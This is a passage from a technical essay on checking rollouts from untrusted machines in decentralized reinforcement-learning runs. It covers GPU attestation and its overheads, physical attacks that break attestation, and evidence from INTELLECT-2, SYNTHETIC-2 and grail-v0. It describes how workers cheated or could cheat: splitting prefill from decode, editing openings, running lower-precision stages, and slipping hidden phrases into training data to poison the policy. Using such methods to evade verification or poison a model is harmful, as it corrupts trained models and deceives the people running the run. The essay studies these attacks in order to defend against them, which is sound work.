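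If rollouts were unsigned, a worker could pass attestation on one machine and generate them on another. To prevent this, the measured software can create a signing key inside the protected virtual machine and include the public half in the CPU's report. The private half never leaves the encrypted memory. The validator checks the reports once and after that only needs to check the signature on each rollout.

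As long as the hardware protection holds, this arrangement stops several cheats that other checks detect poorly or not at all. The prefill–decode split fails because the measured software doesn't accept completions from outside. Substituting a neighbouring checkpoint fails because its checksum is different, however similar the weights are. Rounding differences don't matter because nobody compares activations or token scores, so there is no tolerance for a worker to exploit. The virtual machine could also run the answer checker and the tools, but the organizers would have to isolate any code the model writes from the signing key.

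Encryption can also make it harder to choose completions dishonestly. If the software encrypts each rollout so that only the organizers can read it, the owner can't search for ones that suit an attack. But confidential computing doesn't stop the owner from seeing roughly how long generation takes or switching off the machine, so the owner could still withhold groups with long completions.

A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it works correctly. If the inference engine had a bug that let the owner take control of it, the reports would still match.

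### Which GPUs support it, and how much they slow down

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for one of its confidential-computing products, includes the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, together with certain Intel and AMD server processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Rubin generation.

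In NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company puts performance at 98% of normal. Other measurements range from almost no loss to about two fifths. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and ordinary runs on the same machine. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented cloud machine. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, studied a machine that repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU's memory. The last two papers state the gap relative to the slower, protected run. The table converts all results to the share of normal throughput lost:

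| Source | Setup | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, modified software | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |
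| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping models | 31% to 41% |

Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so someone outside the company should check their low figures. But Asad and Grunseid do explain why the losses vary so much. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed, and the delay comes from the encrypted connection, which adds about 12 microseconds to every command the CPU sends. In a test with vLLM, each decoding step involved about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and sending them as a single batch, if it also copies new tokens back to the CPU without making the GPU wait.

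Long completions reduce the loss further when several GPUs share a model, because encrypting the traffic between the GPUs takes the most time during prefill. With eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14% for 256-token completions to 1% for 2,048-token completions.

Encrypting transfers to the GPU makes loading a new checkpoint much slower. Asad and Grunseid give speeds of 10 and 3.5 gigabytes a second for encrypted transfers, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, INTELLECT-2's 62-gigabyte checkpoints would take 6 to 18 seconds to load instead of about one second. But a worker would load a new checkpoint at most once every 22 minutes, so it would lose little more than 1% of its time at worst. Such a run wouldn't have the large losses that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues measured.

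### What happens to a run on consumer cards

INTELLECT-2 accepted machines with four RTX 3090s. That card, like the rest of NVIDIA's consumer GeForce line, is not on the list of platforms that support confidential computing, and neither is the A100, from the generation before the H100. Some newer hardware also lacks support, including DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small Blackwell machine, as a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms.

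If the organizers required attestation, people could no longer contribute with the cards they already have. They could still rent a suitable machine, as Wang and colleagues did, but the run would then depend on the data centres that own such machines.

Organizers could accept both attested and unattested workers and audit only the unattested ones. This would keep the volunteers, but an attacker could join with a consumer card. Organizers could instead require attestation only for validators. Checking takes much less GPU time than generation, so most machines could still be ordinary ones. Strangers could then run validators too, because the signed result would show that the agreed check had run.

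### When the owner is the suspect

Confidential computing suits a cloud customer who wants protection from the provider's software and staff. The provider's machines are in guarded buildings, and a provider caught tampering with them would lose customers. In a decentralized run, the person who might cheat owns the machine, may keep it at home and can open it at any time.

Manufacturers don't promise protection in that situation. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), includes "basic physical attacks" among the threats the design covers but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". In October 2025, researchers disclosed that they had used physical attacks to break the attestation of current Intel and AMD server processors, which also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such attacks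 are out of scope, and SC Media reports that AMD agrees and that neither company plans a fix.

Someone who has broken their own machine's attestation can present a valid report for software that never ran. They can then sign any text as a rollout, so the assurances about the weights, sampler, seed and output all fail. Attestation still makes cheating harder, since without it a worker would only have to load a smaller model. But it can't be the only defence against an attacker who owns the hardware and is willing to tamper with it.

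### Networks that use attestation

Several decentralized networks rely on attestation to run models on strangers' machines. Targon's *Intel Whitepaper* describes encrypted virtual machines that providers host on their own hardware. Each provider gets a differently encrypted virtual machine, which can start only after an Intel service has checked the hardware's attestation and released the key. A training run could distribute checkpoints this way. Workers would then have no readable copy of the policy to fine-tune unless they broke the protection.

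Chutes' *Confidential compute for AI inference* describes a network whose operators can be anonymous. The network protects the software with Intel's TDX and extends the protection to several GPUs at once. In *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, Agar reports spending nine months on this system and finding the work harder than expected.

COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* requires an H100 or newer. COCOON attests the GPU and also checks that the machine has loaded the correct model, which the GPU's own report would not show.

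These networks run models for customers, and Targon and Chutes emphasize keeping customers' data private. A reinforcement-learning run needs privacy less, but it needs a signature that connects each rollout to the attested software.

### Compared with audits

The costs in this table assume, as before, that an honest rollout costs 0.6 cents to generate, and that validators pay the same for GPU time as workers:

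| | Audits by rerunning prefill | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The validators | The chip makers, the authors of the measured software and anyone with physical access |
| Extra cost per rollout | 0.006 to 0.2 cents if validators check everything, or a twentieth of that for a 5% sample | About 0.01 to 0.13 cents, from slower generation |
| Hardware excluded | None that can run the model | All consumer cards and older data-centre GPUs |
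| After a break | The organizers can improve the check and rerun it on stored rollouts | The affected chips stay unreliable, and valid signatures don't show which rollouts are false |

The range for attestation leaves out unmodified software on the B200, which would add up to 0.4 cents. It also leaves out attestation itself and starting the virtual machine, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. A worker does these only occasionally, so they should add little to the cost of each rollout.

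Trusting the manufacturer means trusting parts that outsiders can't examine. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine whether one of the main data paths between the CPU and GPU was secure, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the software behind it. In other paths, they found weaknesses in how the chips exchange control information and reported them to NVIDIA.

Organizers can also combine attestation with audits. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes accepting attested results provisionally while letting other participants challenge them later. In a training run, validators could keep auditing a small share of the attested rollouts. If a machine repeatedly failed these audits, the organizers would have reason to suspect its attestation, software or hardware.

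The organizers could then ban the chip instead of just the worker's account. Registering a new account may cost no more than a deposit, but a banned attacker would need another processor with a valid certificate. The attacker in the earlier example needed about 202 identities to get enough poisoned completions past the audits, which would now mean breaking the attestation on about 202 processors. Chip bans wouldn't help against false rollouts that the audits can't detect, because the attacker could keep submitting those from a single compromised machine.

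## How have the checks worked in live runs?

At least three projects have used these checks on strangers' machines: INTELLECT-2, SYNTHETIC-2 and grail-v0. All three report that checking took far less computation than generation. It is much less clear how well the checks caught cheating, because nearly all the published results come from the operators, and no operator has reported how many false rollouts got through.

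### One training step in INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar and colleagues report on two experiments, the main run and a shorter one with target lengths of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The table follows one checkpoint through the shorter experiment. The times up to minute 36 come from the averages they report. The last two rows assume that the trainer published a checkpoint every 22 minutes, the length of a training step.

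| Minutes after publication | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Relay servers start sending the 62 gigabytes of weights |
| 14 | All workers have the weights |
| 24 | The first file of rollouts arrives |
| 25 | The validators have typically finished checking that file |
| 36 | The validators have accepted enough rollouts for a batch |
| 44 | The trainer finishes an earlier step and starts on this batch |
| 66 | The trainer publishes the checkpoint that results from it |

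The trainer published newer checkpoints at minutes 22 and 44, so the rollouts were two steps old when the trainer started to use them. Workers with fast connections got the weights before minute 14 and started early, and machines with H100s finished their files sooner.

In this experiment, the batch was ready about eight minutes before the trainer needed it, so the validators could have taken longer without delaying training. The main run had almost no spare time. Its batch was complete at minute 43, 29 minutes after the broadcast, and two 21-minute training steps end at minute 42. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that a delay of four or five steps instead of two could keep validation and several other tasks from holding up training. Each additional step would give the validators about 21 more minutes, but the trainer would learn from older text.

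Creating the verification fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%, because each worker computes them on its CPU while its GPU keeps generating.

### What INTELLECT-2 reported about cheating

A worker whose file was rejected was slashed and expelled, and it also lost access to new checkpoints, because the relay servers accepted connections only from active workers. Jaghouar and colleagues show that the overhead of the checks was manageable. But they don't report how many files the validators rejected, how many workers they expelled or whether they caught any cheating, so it's unclear how often the checks were needed or how often they failed.

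Workers may have had little reason to cheat. The run used a test version of Prime Intellect's coordination network, and tokens on test networks normally have no market value. The report lists 18 contributors, mostly by online handle, at least one of whom is also an author. The run was probably a mild test of the defences, even if that list is incomplete.

The finished model's performance is only weak evidence that the rollouts were genuine. Compared with QwQ-32B, the starting model, it improved from 76.6 to 78.8 on competition mathematics problems and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but its instruction-following score fell from 83.4 to 81.5. It also didn't learn to keep to its target lengths. Jaghouar and colleagues offer ordinary explanations for most of this: QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, the new training covered only mathematics and code, and the runs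 were short. Without a matching run on trusted machines, we can't tell whether false rollouts also contributed. A few poisoned rollouts could easily have gone unnoticed, since the phrase attack in *Hail to the Thief* barely lowered the rewards.

### SYNTHETIC-2 and its 37 slashes

SYNTHETIC-2 was a much larger operation, although it produced a dataset and didn't train a model. According to Prime Intellect, 1,253 GPUs took part and generated four million reasoning texts. Of the GPUs, 736 were H100s or H200s in eight-GPU machines, and many of the others were consumer cards. The models didn't change during the run, so it didn't test whether validators can distinguish neighbouring checkpoints.

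The largest of the models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, needs more memory than most single machines have, so Prime Intellect used pipeline parallelism. It split the model into stages, each a group of consecutive layers on a different machine. Each machine passes its hidden states to the next.

In the extended version of TOPLOC, the validator first checks the output of the last stage. If it matches, the validator accepts the whole group's work, because an error in any stage should carry through to the end. If it doesn't match, the validator replays the stages in order until it finds the first faulty one. Suppose four machines share a model, and the second runs its layers with 4-bit weights to save compute. The validator finds the first error at the second stage and slashes only that machine, because the third and fourth produced wrong outputs only as a result of receiving wrong inputs.

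This procedure can miss a stage run at lower precision, because the replay starts only if the last stage fails the check. Ong and colleagues could barely distinguish FP8 from bfloat16 when a whole model ran in FP8. If only one stage in four runs in FP8, the difference at the last stage is presumably smaller, so that stage may pass the check and the replay would not start.

Prime Intellect's false-positive rate of 0.000925% treats all 37 slashes as mistakes. To call a slash a false positive, someone has to know that the worker was honest, and the company doesn't explain how it established this. Two explanations seem plausible:

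- Prime Intellect investigated all 37 cases and found an honest worker each time. The false-positive rate is then about right, but the checks didn't catch anyone who was cheating.
- It counted every slash as a mistake without investigating, to be on the safe side. Some of the 37 may then have been real cheats, and the rate is an upper limit.

Under the first explanation, either hardly anyone cheated or the checks missed those who did. The number of false samples that could have escaped depends on how detectable they were. Suppose the validators checked every sample. If each check had an 80% chance of catching a false sample, the chance of missing two out of two would be only 4%. If each check had a 1% chance, the chance of missing 300 out of 300 would be about 5%. So if the checks caught nothing, that would be good evidence that nobody used an obviously wrong model, but almost no evidence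 against subtle changes and none against attacks that the checks can't detect.

Under the second explanation, the run may have had up to 37 successes, but the number of misses is still unknown. A false-positive rate doesn't measure misses, since a validator that accepted every file would have a rate of zero and still miss every bad file.

The tiny percentage also depends on dividing by all four million samples. Prime Intellect says it checked the samples but doesn't say what share of them. If the validators examined only 5%, the rate per checked sample would be 20 times as high, or 0.0185%.

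The risk per machine matters more to someone deciding whether to contribute one. The run used 92 machines with eight GPUs each and 517 other GPUs, so at most 609 machines took part. Prime Intellect counted all of the slashes as mistakes. If each slash hit a different machine, at least 6% of all machines wrongly lost money or standing in a run that lasted only days.

A false sample could also have affected later training. For part of the dataset, Prime Intellect had three smaller models attempt each problem and recorded how often they succeeded, so developers could choose problems of suitable difficulty. A worker that secretly used a weaker model would have made problems look harder than they were.

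### Cheating on grail-v0

Among the three projects, only grail-v0's operators describe actual cheating. The network ran on Bittensor, a blockchain system that pays people in tradable tokens for work on AI. Workers got the prefill–decode split and edited openings past the hidden-state check, despite its calculated 148 bits of security. Templar Research added its tests of token probabilities in response.

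The pay formula gave workers a strong reason to find such shortcuts. A worker running the standard software on one A100 produced about 128 rollouts in a six-minute window, while the best worker produced more than 7,000, about 55 times as many. Because the score grows with the fourth power of a worker's share, the best worker's score was about nine million times as high.

Templar Research attributes the difference to more GPUs and better software, and 55 A100s would be enough to explain it. But a worker that had found a shortcut the checks missed could also have had high output and risen in the ranking in the same way.

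The formula may also have concentrated generation among a few workers. Templar Research bases its training curves on about 440 prompts per window with 16 completions each, or roughly 7,000 rollouts, which the best worker could produce alone. If that worker wanted to change the policy, it could supply far more than the quarter of completions that the attacker supplied in *Hail to the Thief*.

The published training run lasted 100 windows, or about ten hours, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. The model improved considerably on three sets of problems:

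| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.9% | 72.2% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 12.7% | 47.6% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 7.5% | 25% |

Of the three projects, Templar Research came closest to a control experiment by comparing its system with a conventional one that used fresh rollouts. The similar scores suggest that false rollouts didn't do much damage to the model's mathematical ability. The comparison used only one run of each kind, though Templar Research says that five internal runs with the same settings ended up at nearly the same level. Accuracy on mathematics also wouldn't reveal a hidden phrase or a habit that leaves the answers correct.

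The operators write that false positives in the hidden-state check are "essentially nonexistent", but they don't say how many workers they banned or how many rollouts they checked. They published the code and streamed the training data and logs live, so an outsider could have counted the failures and looked for attacks that the validators missed, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

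Miahi and Belilovsky describe a later deployment with 7-billion-parameter models. They ran three trials on mathematics and three on programming, with anonymous workers who didn't disclose their hardware. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about 50 percentage points in both subjects, and results varied little between trials. These repeated trials support the claim that training can be stable with unknown workers better than a single run would. But Miahi also wrote the original grail-v0 report, so the evidence isn't independent, and the paper gives no figures on cheating or bans.

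The later system also changed how long a rollout can influence training, because the trainer keeps rollouts from several windows in a buffer and draws from them repeatedly, favoring newer ones. The trainer could use a false rollout in the buffer in more than one window unless the validators had it removed.

### What independent evidence would look like

The independent tests of these methods took place in laboratories. Karvonen et al. and Baser et al. created false results themselves, so they knew which ones a check should reject, and both groups found changes that TOPLOC missed. Live runs involve real workers, real hardware and very large numbers of rollouts, but nobody knows which of the accepted rollouts were false.

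Operators could combine the two by secretly submitting false rollouts through ordinary worker accounts and removing them before training. If the validators rejected 300 out of 300 false rollouts of one kind, the operators could be 95% confident that the miss rate for that kind was below about 1%. They would need a separate test for each attack, such as substituting a 4-bit model, using the previous checkpoint or inserting a phrase into genuine text. None of the three projects has reported such a test.

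Ideally, an outsider would choose the attacks used to test a check, because its designers tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. Workers on grail-v0 found two attacks that its designers had not covered.

### Who still relies on untrusted workers?

Grail's future became uncertain in 2026. Covenant AI lists Grail as one of three connected subnets it built on Bittensor, along with Templar for pre-training and Basilica for computing power. In March, *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) described the company's best-known project, Covenant-72B, which about 20 participants helped train, each using eight B200 GPUs. The project involved pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, so there were no rollouts to verify.

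A month later, the company left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* quotes the company's founder, Sam Dare, as saying that the network's promise to be free of any single controlling entity was "a lie". He accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied having the power to do so. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, whose author declares a financial interest in the subject, also dates the departure to April 2026.

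The dispute matters for verification because grail-v0 used Bittensor to identify and pay workers and to record which ones were trusted. The checks on hidden states and tokens would work without a blockchain. But a ban deters only workers who expect to be paid for future windows, and if a third party could stop those payments, honest work would lose its advantage over cheating. It is unclear whether Covenant has continued grail elsewhere.

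Prime Intellect announced in July 2025 that it would use the SYNTHETIC-2 tasks for another distributed reinforcement-learning run. But it trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on its own cluster. It is unclear whether the company has since trained a model with untrusted workers again.

Nodes in Gensyn's RL Swarm network may run different models, so they have no single set of weights for comparing fingerprints or replaying random draws. A node can run the answer checker on an incoming completion, but it can do little to find out which model wrote the text.
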